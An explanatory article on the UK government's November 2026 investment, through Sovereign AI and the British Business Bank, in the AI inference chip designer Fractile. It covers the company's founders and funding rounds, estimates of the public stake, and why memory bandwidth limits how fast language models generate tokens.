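# The UK government's investment in the AI chip company Fractile (November 2026)

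## What did the British government buy into in November 2026?

Fractile is a British company that designs computer chips for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. It has sites in London and Bristol and plans to launch its first commercial chip in 2027. On 11 November 2026 the UK government announced that two public bodies, Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, had invested in Fractile alongside a large group of private investors. Sovereign AI is a government unit that backs AI companies based in Britain and has its own venture fund. The British Business Bank is the state-owned development bank that supports finance for smaller and growing companies. The funding round raised $720 million in total, a little over £500 million.

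The government set out its reasons in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), a press release published jointly with the business department and the bank. Ministers want Britain to lead the world in the technology that powers AI, and to rely less on foreign technology and "fragile overseas supply chains". They also expect skilled jobs and industrial renewal. These aims reflect an old British complaint that the country has good scientific ideas but other countries build the industries that grow out of them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated this complaint on the day of the announcement.

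Jobs are the most concrete of the three aims. In February 2026 Narayan announced that Fractile would spend £100 million over three years on its London and Bristol sites and on a new engineering facility. Pratty (2026), in *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations*, reported that the company did not respond when asked where the money would come from. The two funding rounds listed in the article totalled only $37.5 million. Fractile has since raised many times that amount, so it can now afford the plan.

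Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, called Fractile "a fantastic British success story". Joséphine Kant, the investment partner at Sovereign AI, wrote more cautiously of an "ambitious challenge" and of "potential". Her description is closer to the facts, since Fractile has yet to sell a chip.

### The company and its founders

Most accounts credit Walter Goodwin alone with founding Fractile. Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026) reports that he founded it in 2022 as a doctoral student at Oxford University's robotics institute. He researched how robots learn and, in particular, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Walter Goodwin*, how a machine might remember experiences and draw on them in new situations. He is now Fractile's chief executive.

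Dharampal-Hornby (2026), in *Chip maker Fractile in talks to raise $200m at unicorn valuation*, names Yuhang Song, another Oxford doctoral student, as Fractile's second founder and former chief technology officer. Song says in The Star's *Oxford AI star Song Yuhang returns to China* (2026) that the two founders started the project in 2021, with Song as "the leading founder at the time".

The UK's public register of companies supports Song at least in part. Companies House's *Company Overview for FRACTILE LTD (14143636)* shows that the business was incorporated on 31 May 2022 as Neu Edge Ltd and renamed Fractile in August 2023. Companies House lists Song as a director from the first day and Goodwin only from 10 February 2023, with no other director in between. A directorship is a legal office and does not settle who had the idea or did the work, but Song's is hard to reconcile with a history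 that leaves Song out. The two starting dates are easier to reconcile, because a project can run for a year before anyone registers a company.

Song left in the early summer of 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told Pratty's publication, Sifted, that colleagues had raised concerns about Song's links to China, and two of the three pointed to Song's earlier degree from a Chinese university with military ties. Fractile says Song left "to pursue other technical and business interests". City AM's *China ties force co-founder exit at UK AI startup Fractile* reports that nobody has suggested any wrongdoing by Song or any transfer of intellectual property. It also quotes Suki Fuller, who advises startups and believes American investors will not fund a company if a founder or senior executive studied at a Chinese university with military ties. Song now works at Nanjing University.

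Fractile had received public money before the November investment. According to Song, the company had raised $6.3 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds speculative research.

### Training, inference and tokens

Fractile's chip is meant for inference, one of the two jobs that AI hardware does. The other is training. A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model over enormous quantities of text, compare its predictions of what comes next with what actually comes next, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the computer uses them to answer a user's question. Sovereign AI (2026), announcing its investment in another British chip company, described inference as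 the stage at which trained models "generate responses, make decisions and perform real-world tasks". A developer pays to train a given model once, or a few times, but pays for inference whenever anybody uses it.

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. A long word such as "unbelievable" might take three. A model ordinarily produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The computer therefore cannot work on different parts of a long answer at once, and the number of tokens it produces each second determines how long the user waits.

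As an extreme example, Fractile says that some tasks now require as many as 100 million tokens of output and that current chips produce about 40 tokens a second (Startup Mag, 2026). At that speed, the output would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Finishing in one day would require nearly 1,160 tokens a second.

The arithmetic is right, but the example comes from the company, and most uses of AI are very different. At the same speed, a chatbot takes ten seconds to write a 400-token reply, and many users would hardly notice if it took one second. The argument for much faster chips is strongest when somebody is waiting for a model that works alone for a long time on a hard problem, writing out its reasoning and trying one approach after another.

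Most AI models today are trained and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for computer graphics. The leading supplier is the American company Nvidia. GPUs suit AI well because they can carry out many calculations at once. UKTN's *UK AI chip startup emerges from stealth with £12m* (2024) reported Fractile's argument that the chips in general use are good for training models but poorly suited to running them, which is called inference. National Technology News' *British chipmaker Fractile completes $220m raise to accelerate product development* notes that chips built for fast inference are less useful for training. So even if Fractile succeeds completely, British organisations that want to train large models will still need other companies' hardware.

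### From a design to a product

Fractile designs chips, though headlines often call it a chip maker. In the chip industry, different companies usually handle design and manufacturing. A designer decides what the chip will do, how its circuits fit together and where each one sits on the silicon, and produces a set of computer files. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, uses those files to print the circuits onto discs of silicon. An advanced foundry costs billions of pounds to build and very few companies run one, whereas a design company mainly needs engineers, software and enough money to pay the foundry.

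Britain is much stronger in chip design than in chip manufacturing. Tabahriti (2026), in *UK-backed AI chip startup Fractile hits $7 billion valuation in funding round*, notes that the Cambridge company Arm designs chips used in billions of devices, while Britain's manufacturing industry remains small compared with those of the United States and Asia. Reynolds said that the deal would help Britain "make the chips" for AI at home, but Fractile does not itself do much of the work involved in making them.

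A new chip design goes through several stages and can fail at any of them. Engineers first settle the architecture, the overall plan of the chip, and test it in simulation, using ordinary computers to imitate the chip before it exists. Simulation costs little and is easy to repeat, but it is only as good as its assumptions about heat, electrical noise and manufacturing faults. The engineers then spend a long time checking the detailed design for errors, a stage called verification. When they are satisfied, they send the final files to the foundry, a step called tape-out. A mistake found after tape-out can delay the chip by months and require a second payment to the foundry.

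The foundry then delivers the first physical samples. Engineers mount them in packages that connect them to a circuit board, switch them on and test whether they behave as the simulation predicted. Companies often make small test chips along the way to try out one part of the design before they commit to all of it. Before a working sample can become a product, the foundry has to produce the chip in large numbers with few enough defects to make it affordable, and the designer has to supply software that lets customers run their models on it.

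Fractile has moved partway along this path in two years. Kahn (2024) reported in *Startup with ‘radical’ concept for AI chips emerges from stealth* that in July 2024 the company employed 14 people and had tested its designs only in simulation. By May 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), it had disclosed results from simulation and from small pieces of silicon, but none comparing a full system running at scale with GPUs. The money it raised that month was enough to pay for tape-out, software and the first work with customers, but not for full production. In November, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* that the company had prototypes but no commercial product.

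Investors expect production to build up in the second half of 2027, according to *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026), a report on the trade site HedgeCo.Net. That is later than Fractile's backers once hoped. The venture firm Inovia's *Walter Goodwin biography*, written when the company had raised only $17 million, gives 2026 as the date by which the first chips would arrive. A one-year delay is not unusual for a new kind of chip, but delays matter more in this market than in most. Kahn pointed out that a new design needs at least two years to reach full production, and that by then AI developers may want something different from their hardware. Unlike GPUs, which are more general, specialised chips often cannot adapt to such a change.

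### What an equity round buys

Sovereign AI invests directly in companies rather than giving them grants or loans. As the law firm Travers Smith explains in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, it invests alongside private investors and on commercial terms, so that taxpayers share in any gain.

Startups usually raise this sort of money in successive rounds named by letter, and Fractile's November round was its Series C. In an equity round, the company creates new shares and sells them for cash to buyers, who become part-owners. The company spends the cash on engineers, foundry bills and other costs.

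A company and its new investors set the share price by agreeing what the company is worth. Suppose a company has 90 million shares and the investors agree that it is worth £90 million before they invest. This is the pre-money valuation, and it makes each share worth £1. The investors pay £10 million for 10 million new shares. The company now has 100 million shares and an extra £10 million in the bank, so its post-money valuation is £100 million and the new investors own 10% of it. The earlier owners' stake falls from 100% to 90%, even though they have sold no shares.

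Evertiq reports Fractile's $7 billion valuation as post-money, which puts the company's value before the investment at $6.28 billion. If the whole $720 million went on new shares, the round's investors together bought about 10.3% of the company. If the $7 billion were a pre-money figure, their share would be 9.3%. Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank were two of at least nineteen investors, so together they bought a smaller share than that.

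Fractile's $7 billion valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone paid for the company. Fractile is a private limited company, so its shares don't trade on a stock market, where buyers and sellers could test that price every day. New investors in startups also tend to receive shares with extra protections, such as the right to get their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. When they do, applying the price of those shares to all the others overstates what older shares without the protections would sell for. Fractile has no product on the market, so there are no chip sales to check the valuation against. Investors had valued the company at roughly $1 billion as recently as May.

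Under British company law, most shareholder decisions need more than half of the votes, and the most important ones, such as changing the company's constitution, need three quarters. A shareholder with less than a tenth of the votes cannot pass or block a decision alone. Investors sometimes negotiate further rights by contract, such as a board seat or a veto over a sale, but the shares alone would not let the government tell Fractile where to make its chips or who to sell them to.

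In November the government bought a minority shareholding in a company without a product on sale. The holding will gain value if the chip works and customers want it, and could become worthless otherwise. The investment did not entitle the state to any chips. The government arranged that separately, announcing on 6 December that it would become an early customer. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) puts the contracts at £146.8 million, which Fractile shares with two other British companies, OLIX and Lumai.

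## How large was the funding round, and who paid for it?

The government announced the round in pounds and Fractile announced it in dollars, so the figures look further apart than they are. The Cabinet Office said the round was worth "over £500 million" and the company "over £5 billion". Fractile told Reuters that it had raised $720 million. Reuters attributed a valuation of $7 billion to an unnamed person involved in the deal.

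At the exchange rate Reuters used, £0.7492 to the dollar, $720 million is £539 million and $7 billion is £5.24 billion, so the official figures match the dollar figures, converted and rounded down. Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026) gives a valuation of "$5 billion-plus" in a note on TechCrunch's report of the deal. This looks like the government's figure with the wrong currency sign, as £5 billion was about $6.67 billion.

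The size of the round is better supported than the valuation. EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) reports that Goodwin gave the $720 million figure in a LinkedIn post. Fractile has not confirmed the $7 billion valuation. Stanciuc notes that the Financial Times reported the same valuation, citing people familiar with the deal. Those people may also have been Reuters' sources. The government's figure of "over £5 billion" is the nearest thing to an on-the-record confirmation, and officials had reason to know the price because two public bodies bought shares in the round.

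The government's figure of above £5 billion also slightly supports Evertiq's description of the $7 billion as post-money. If Evertiq is right, the pre-money value was $6.28 billion, or only £4.70 billion, so the government must have included the new cash to get above £5 billion. If $7 billion had been the pre-money value, Fractile would have ended up worth $7.72 billion, or £5.78 billion, which a press office would probably have described as "nearly £6 billion".

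### The share filings

A British company that issues new shares must tell Companies House within a month how many it issued and what the buyers paid. The total in Fractile's filings differs slightly from the announced one. Nexithon Technologies reports that Fractile issued £577 million of Series C shares between 9 September and 23 October 2026, which it converts to about $774 million. This figure is second-hand, as Nexithon credits Tech Funding News, a startup news site, with tracking the filings.

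If it is right, Fractile issued about £38 million (7%) more in shares than it announced. Exchange rates can't explain the difference, because £577 million would equal $720 million only if the pound were worth about $1.25, and it was worth $1.33 on the day of the announcement.

Fractile has not explained the difference. Some investors may have lent the company money earlier in the year on the understanding that the loans would later turn into shares. Startups often borrow this way between rounds. When such a loan converts, the company reports the shares as paid for even though no new cash arrives, so it might reasonably leave them out of an announcement about new money. Alternatively, the company may have agreed to more investment after settling on the figure it would publish. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The gap makes little difference to the investors' stake, since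 £577 million of shares is 11.0% of the company instead of 10.3%.

Fractile started issuing the shares two months before ministers announced the investment on 11 November, and the last of those in the reported filings came 19 days before the announcement. If the shares for Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank were among them, the state already owned part of Fractile at the time of the announcement. If the two funds received their shares later, the Series C was larger than £577 million.

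### The investors

Four American venture capital firms led the round: Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint. A lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company and usually invests one of the largest sums. Other investors then decide whether to join on those terms.

Founders Fund, the firm of the technology investor Peter Thiel, had also co-led Fractile's previous round in May. The other three leads, Thrive, Lightspeed and Redpoint, were new investors. The difference matters in judging the price, because an investor that already owns shares gains on paper when a new round values them highly. The new investors had no earlier shares and would have benefited from a lower price, but they still agreed to this one.

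The other investors included BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, two very large asset managers that invest pensions and other savings, mostly in companies already on the stock market. They also included CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Shopify Ventures, which belongs to the Canadian online-retail company Shopify. The rest of Evertiq's list, which comes from Fractile, includes DST Global, Bain Capital Ventures, SV Angel, Georgian, 20VC, the London firm Balderton and Elad Gil, an American who invests in startups. Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank appear in the middle of the list.

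Fractile's earlier backers bought more shares too. Nexithon Technologies names Accel, Conviction, Cocoa, Factorial Funds, Felicis, Gigascale and Kindred as returning investors. It also names three new investors missing from Evertiq's list: Dragoneer, Nebular and Entropy. HedgeCo.Net's report, *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C*, confirms Dragoneer and three of the returning firms.

Together these lists contain 27 investors, 25 of them private, but none gives the amount that any investor paid. An equal split would have been £20 million each, though the lead investors almost certainly paid more and many of the others less.

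### From $15 million to $720 million

Fractile's first large investment was a seed round of $15 million in July 2024. Fractile's founder, Goodwin, told Fortune (2024) that the company would spend the money on further simulation and on progress towards a first physical test chip. *Fractile Raises $15 Million in Seed Funding* (2024), published by the law firm that advised Fractile, also called Goodwin, names the lead investors as Kindred Capital, Oxford Science Enterprises and the NATO Innovation Fund, with Inovia Capital, Cocoa and several individuals also taking part.

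Oxford Science Enterprises invests in companies that grow out of research at Oxford University. Britain and other NATO members finance the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund, so some British public money had gone into Fractile shares more than two years before the November deal. If the fund has kept its shares, Britain also has a small indirect stake in Fractile, bought at a far lower price. Song says Fractile received $6.3 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency is not on the lists of investors, probably because it mostly funds research rather than buying shares.

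The records of these early years are patchy. CompanyTrack's *FRACTILE LTD*, an unofficial copy of the public register, lists 17 share issues up to September 2025, which raised a total of £13.91 million. That is about $18 million, close to the $17 million that Inovia gave as Fractile's total but well short of the $37.5 million in two rounds that Pratty counted in February 2026. A further round in the last months of 2025 would account for the difference and explain why Fractile called its next one a Series B, the usual name for the round after a Series A. Alternatively, the $37.5 million may include grants or money counted twice.

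The same copy of the register shows that buyers paid £18 a share in January 2025, in two small purchases of £50,000 and £20,000. Fractile then had about 1.2 million shares, so the company was worth roughly £22 million at that price, less than 0.5% of the valuation investors accepted in November 2026.

Most of the increase came in 2026. According to Dharampal-Hornby, the Financial Times reported in March that Fractile was in talks with Accel and Oxford Science Enterprises about a $200 million investment at a $1 billion valuation. The company closed its Series B in May at $220 million. UKTN's *Fractile raises £162.8m to boost AI inference chip development* (2026) gives the sum in sterling as £162.8 million. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Lead Investors on Fractile’s US$220 Million Funding Round* (2026) names Accel, Factorial Funds and Founders Fund as the lead investors. Six other firms,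 including Conviction, Felicis and 8VC, also invested, and existing shareholders bought more shares.

By August Fractile was seeking a valuation more than six times as high. Dina (2026), in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*, relays a Bloomberg report that Fractile was in advanced talks with investors at a pre-money valuation of $6.5 billion, after reaching an initial agreement to supply chips to the American AI company Anthropic. Fractile expected to raise about $600 million. Bloomberg's sources said some of this money was invested at a lower valuation, but they did not give the amount or name the investors.

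The final terms were close to those of August. A pre-money valuation of $6.5 billion plus $720 million of new money makes $7.22 billion, which newspapers could have rounded to $7 billion. If the post-money valuation was exactly $7 billion, the investors had negotiated the pre-money figure down by about 3%. The published numbers are too rough to show which happened. The round grew by about a fifth between August and November, so Fractile had no trouble finding investors near the price it wanted.

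Nexithon Technologies describes the November valuation as seven times the one in May. That overstates how much a share rose in value, because the $7 billion is a post-money figure. The fair comparison is between Fractile's value just after the May round and its value just before the November money arrived. If the $1 billion in May was a post-money figure, a share became 6.3 times as valuable ($6.28 billion divided by $1 billion). If it was pre-money, Fractile was worth $1.22 billion after the May round, and the multiple is 5.1. An investor who put in $10 million in May held shares worth between $51 million and $63 million on paper six months later.

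Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank invested after most of this rise, unless they were among the investors who paid the lower price that Bloomberg mentioned. In May, the same money would have bought a stake at least five times as large.

### How much did the public funds pay?

The government has not published how much either fund invested, as EconoTimes pointed out on the day of the announcement. When the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the purchase contracts in December, it gave their combined value to the nearest £100,000 but mentioned the November investment without giving an amount.

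The government had announced an earlier chip deal in the same way. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced an investment in OLIX, a London company that also designs inference chips, as part of a "nine-figure fundraise", but did not give Sovereign AI's share.

At £0.7492 to the dollar, £50 million is $66.7 million, which would have bought a little under 1% of a company valued at $7 billion. The table applies the same calculation to other amounts, assuming every investor paid the same price.

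| Public money invested | Share of the £539 million round | Stake in Fractile |
|---|---|---|
| £25 million | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| £50 million | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| £100 million | 18.5% | 1.9% |
| £200 million | 37.1% | 3.8% |

The assumption about price may be wrong. If the public funds bought at half the final price, for example, their stake would be about twice as large for the same money.

Shortly before the announcement, the Telegraph reported that Sovereign AI was putting "hundreds of millions of pounds" into Fractile. The story, summarised in Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, also described a round of about $700 million at a valuation of $6.5 billion. The Telegraph was right that an announcement was coming and nearly right about the size of the round, but its figure for Sovereign AI's investment is much harder to believe.

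"Hundreds of millions" means at least £200 million, or 37% of the round. Even if the four lead investors had supplied all of the remaining £339 million, they would have averaged £85 million each, and Sovereign AI would have paid more than twice as much as a typical lead without being one. An investment of £200 million would also have used 40% of the unit's funding on one company. In 2025 the government promised Sovereign AI up to £500 million for all its work, which includes giving startups access to computing power as well as buying shares, and by August 2026 the unit had already bought shares in five other companies. Perhaps "hundreds of millions" described the whole £539 million round, and the Telegraph, or the summary of its story, mistakenly applied it to Sovereign AI's investment alone.

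The list of lead investors gives a rough upper limit on the public stake. If neither public fund paid more than any of the four leads, each fund put in at most about £90 million, and the two together own at most 3.4% of Fractile. Reaching that limit would require all six to have paid the same amount and the other 21 investors to have paid nothing. Those 21 did pay something, so the public stake should be smaller. If the leads supplied half of the money and the remaining 23 investors, including the two public funds, split the rest equally, the two funds put in about £23 million between them and own 0.4%.

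A combined stake of between 0.4% and 3.4% fits what Fractile and the government have published, and a figure in the lower half of that range seems more likely. The stake could be above 3.4%, because lead investors don't always invest the most, and a public fund might prefer not to lead even when it invests heavily.

The public register should eventually show who owns how much of Fractile, because private companies in Britain file a confirmation statement every year that includes changes to their list of shareholders. According to CompanyTrack, Song, a co-founder, had about 16% of Fractile's shares in two holdings in August 2025, a year after leaving the company. One holding in Goodwin's name came to 7.2%. New shares issued since then will have reduced both percentages, but unless Song has sold a large part of the 16% stake, Song probably still owns more of Fractile than the two public funds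 together. Fractile's 2025 statement covered the period to 2 August. If it keeps to that date, the first statement to cover the Series C will be due in August 2027.

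## Why does memory limit how fast an AI model can answer?

Goodwin's case for Fractile depends on his claim that inference speed is limited "above all" by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can read from its memory each second. The claim, which he made in a blog post that BusinessCloud quoted in May 2026, is mostly right.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes a long document into a chatbot and asks for a summary. All the tokens of the prompt already exist, so the chip can process them in parallel, in a stage called prefill. During this stage the model calculates two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and the chip stores them in the key-value cache. The model uses the cache to refer back to earlier text. Without it, the chip would have to repeat those calculations for the whole text every time it produced a new token.

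The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. For each token, the chip reads the weights it needs and the entire cache from memory, does the calculation, and adds the new token's keys and values to the cache. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that calculation speed often limits prefill, while memory limits decode.

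The two stages differ in how many operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. *Sangam* (Kiyawat, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calculates this for Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, with eight users who have each sent a 128-token prompt. In prefill, the steps that use the weights perform roughly 680 to 800 operations per byte. In decode, the same steps perform eight, one for each user, and the steps that read the cache perform only one. A modern chip can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so during decode it spends most of its time waiting for data.

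### The speed limit for one user

Since the chip must read the weights and the cache for every token, its memory sets a maximum speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, stored at one byte each, requires the chip to read 100 gigabytes (GB) per token, ignoring the cache. Nvidia's B200 GPU can read 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) a second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), so the user gets at most 80 tokens a second however fast the chip calculates. Fractile wants about 1,200 tokens a second for very long tasks, according to Pulse 2.0's *Fractile*. With this model, that would require reading 120 terabytes a second, fifteen times what the B200 offers.

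Engineers can raise the limit without a new kind of memory. They can store each weight in fewer bits, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Patel and Singh calculate that a B200's limit for a model with 70 billion weights rises from 57 tokens a second at 16 bits per weight to 229 at four bits. Engineers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check in a single pass, so that reading the weights once yields more than one token. A third method is to split the model across several chips that read their own parts at the same time. Eight B200s could in theory give the user in the example 640 tokens a second, although in practice they would lose time exchanging results. The first two methods make existing GPUs harder to beat, but a chip with faster memory could still be worthwhile because they should work on it too.

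Real chips also fall short of the limit, and those with the fastest memory fall furthest short. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed small language models serving one user on four Nvidia GPUs. The L4, which has a memory bandwidth of 0.3 TB/s, reached 81% of its theoretical speed on one of the models. The H100, with 3.35 TB/s, reached 27% on the same model, so it was less than four times as fast as the L4 despite having eleven times the bandwidth.

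Part of the explanation is that a GPU takes a short, fixed time to start each of the many small calculations needed to produce a token, and faster memory doesn't shorten that time. When Chen removed most of this delay by recording the sequence of calculations in advance, the H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. Even then, the H100 reached only about a third of its limit. Chen's models had seven or eight billion weights, and a larger model should come closer to the limit because the chip spends more time reading weights for each calculation it starts. Still, the results give reason to doubt that ten times the bandwidth would make answers ten times faster.

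### Sharing the weights among many users

Running a chip for one person at a time would be extremely expensive, so providers group users into batches. The chip reads the weights once, uses them to calculate the next token for everyone in the batch, then reads them again for the following token.

In the example, reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds. Each user's token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 200 billion operations in all. With one-byte numbers, a B200 can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it needs 0.044 milliseconds per user. It could calculate tokens for about 280 users in the time it takes to read the weights once. In general:

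batch size at which calculation becomes the limit = operations per second × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The number of weights cancels out, because reading the weights and calculating with them both take proportionally longer in a larger model. Other GPUs have a similar balance. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that calculation becomes the limit on Nvidia's H200 at about 206 operations per byte. With two-byte weights, that means a batch of about 206 users.

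In the example, each user still gets 80 tokens a second with up to about 280 users, while the chip's total output rises from 80 to about 22,500 tokens a second. Batching can therefore cut the cost per token more than 200-fold, but it doesn't speed up anyone's answer. Beyond about 280 users, everyone's answer slows down.

This calculation leaves out the key-value cache, which users cannot share because each has a different conversation. Its size grows with the length of the conversation:

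cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is needed because the chip stores both keys and values. Layers are the successive stages of the model, and heads are parts of a layer that draw information from earlier text in parallel. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, which comes to about a third of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up 1.34 GB, and one of about 131,000 tokens 42.9 GB.

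Suppose the example model has a cache of the same size. A B200 has 192 GB of memory, which leaves 92 GB after the weights. That is enough for 68 short conversations or two long ones, far fewer than 280. Either way, the memory is almost full, and the chip has to read nearly all of it for every token. This takes about 24 milliseconds, so each user gets about 42 tokens a second. In total, the chip produces around 2,800 tokens a second for the 68 users with short conversations and 86 for the two with long ones, so the long conversations cost about 33 times as much per token.

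The 42 tokens a second is close to the 40 that Fractile gives for existing chips. This may be a coincidence, since providers spread large models over many chips and choose batch sizes to suit their costs. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), long contexts have pushed providers to use smaller batches for models that reason at length, which makes those models more expensive to run.

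Newer models need much less cache per token. In a talk covered by ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), d-Matrix estimated that 64 users with a million tokens of context each would need about 935 GB of cache. D-Matrix is an inference-chip company and, like Fractile, has an interest in showing that memory is a problem. Its estimate works out to about 15 GB per user, roughly a twentieth of what Llama 3 70B would need at the same context length, but the total would still fill five B200s.

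Batching also saves less on mixture-of-experts models, which now include many of the largest models. Many of the weights in these models are divided into groups called experts, and only a few experts are used for each token. This greatly helps a single user, because the chips read fewer weights per token. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for any one token (Lynley, 2026, *Model sizes are exploding*, written for d-Matrix). With enough chips to hold K3, the amount read per token is about the same as for the example model.

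When many users share the chips, however, their tokens need different experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each token. If it picked experts at random for 32 users with one token each, it would need about 163 different experts in each of those layers. Serving the users separately would take 256 expert reads (32 × 8), so serving them together saves only 36%. With a model that isn't split into experts, the chip would read the weights once instead of 32 times, saving 97%.

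In a very large batch, the tokens together use every expert, so the chips must read all 2.8 trillion of K3's weights for each round of tokens. That is 27 times as many weights as one token uses, so calculation becomes the limit only when a batch reaches about 7,600 users. This figure is rough, because tokens share some weights and use some experts more than others. Few services could keep that many conversations in memory at once, so in practice memory limits these models even when they are busy.

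### Has memory fallen 25,000-fold behind?

According to Stanciuc, Goodwin also argues that computing performance has grown about a millionfold in 25 years and memory bandwidth only about 40-fold, a 25,000-fold difference. Computing has grown faster, but that difference looks far too large.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied chips released between the mid-2000s and 2025. Computing speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones, while memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If those rates had held for 25 years, computing speed would have grown 32,000- to 183,000-fold and bandwidth 160- to 190-fold, so computing speed would have grown about 170 to 1,100 times as much as bandwidth.

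Ma and Patterson's figures give an even smaller gap. They report that between 2012 and 2022 the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit calculations grew 80-fold while bandwidth grew 17-fold, so the gap widened by a factor of less than five. At that pace it would widen about 50-fold in 25 years. But 64-bit calculations matter far more to scientists than to AI companies, and Nvidia has given them less priority, so this probably understates the gap for AI.

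It is unclear which chips and which memory Goodwin was comparing, but both figures are consistent with a starting point around 2000. If computing speed rose a millionfold to reach the B200's 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, it started at 4.5 billion, roughly what a good desktop processor could do in 2001. A 40-fold rise in bandwidth is close to the increase for a single module of ordinary computer memory, which has gone from about 1 GB a second around 2000 to 51 GB today.

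If that is where the figures came from, they aren't comparable. The computing figure includes the move from desktop processors to GPUs, and from 32-bit numbers to less precise 8-bit ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that counting lower precision as progress nearly doubles the estimated rate of improvement. The memory figure leaves out the move to the much faster memory that AI chips use. If the B200's 8 TB/s is used instead, bandwidth has grown about 8,000-fold and the gap is a factor of 125.

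Fractile can make its case without the larger number, because a B200 can do about 560 operations for every byte it reads, while serving a single user in the example takes only two.

### Fast memory, large memory and cheap memory

Although more bandwidth is useful, chip companies don't use the fastest available memory for everything, because it holds very little data.

The fastest memory is SRAM, which chip companies build into the processor itself. It usually stores each bit in a circuit of six transistors. DRAM stores a bit as an electric charge in a much simpler cell, and has to refresh the charge constantly because it leaks away. D-Matrix says an SRAM cell is about ten times the size of a DRAM cell, so SRAM takes up a lot of expensive processor silicon.

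Ordinary DRAM comes in modules that plug into a circuit board. The latest widely used type, DDR5, holds a lot of data cheaply but connects to the processor through relatively few wires. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but its makers stack the dies and place the stack right beside the processor. The newest version, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack, according to Ma and Patterson.

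The table uses Patel and Singh's figures for a chip from Groq, an American company that relies on SRAM, and Ma and Patterson's for the other two chips. The last column, capacity divided by bandwidth, is the minimum time a chip needs to produce a token if it must read its entire memory for each one.

| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | One Groq chip | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 0.003 milliseconds |
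| HBM | One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 29 milliseconds |
| Ordinary DRAM | One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 0.05 TB/s | 1.25 seconds |

Two DDR5 modules could hold the 100 GB example model, but they would limit it to one token a second. Three HBM4 stacks would allow about 49 tokens a second. Holding the same model in SRAM would take 435 Groq chips.

Groq did build systems on that scale. Patel and Singh report that running a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes about 576 of its chips in nine racks, and that each user gets about 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times the speed of an H100. The chips' combined bandwidth could in theory produce about 330,000 tokens a second. The actual speed is far lower, largely because each token has to pass through groups of chips in turn, so most of the chips are not working on that token at any given moment. With memory this fast, communication between chips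 becomes the main limit.

Long contexts are also difficult for SRAM. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study that modelled the speed of different designs, found that systems with only SRAM lacked the memory to serve Llama 3 70B at a context of 128,000 tokens. Ma and Patterson note that both Groq and Cerebras, another American company that built its chips around SRAM, later had to add external DRAM.

HBM is the usual compromise, but it is expensive. *Total Recall*, Naji's report for the investment bank William Blair, puts its selling price at three to four times that of ordinary DRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of a gigabyte of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, nearly halved between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the earlier trends to return. SRAM has no comparable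 price because customers buy it as part of a processor.

HBM is still getting faster. Ma and Patterson list Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the successor to the B200 generation, with eight HBM4 stacks of up to 2 TB/s each, or about 16 TB/s in total. That would double the limit in the example to 160 tokens a second. Fractile's first chip will therefore have to compete with GPUs about twice as fast at decode as the B200.

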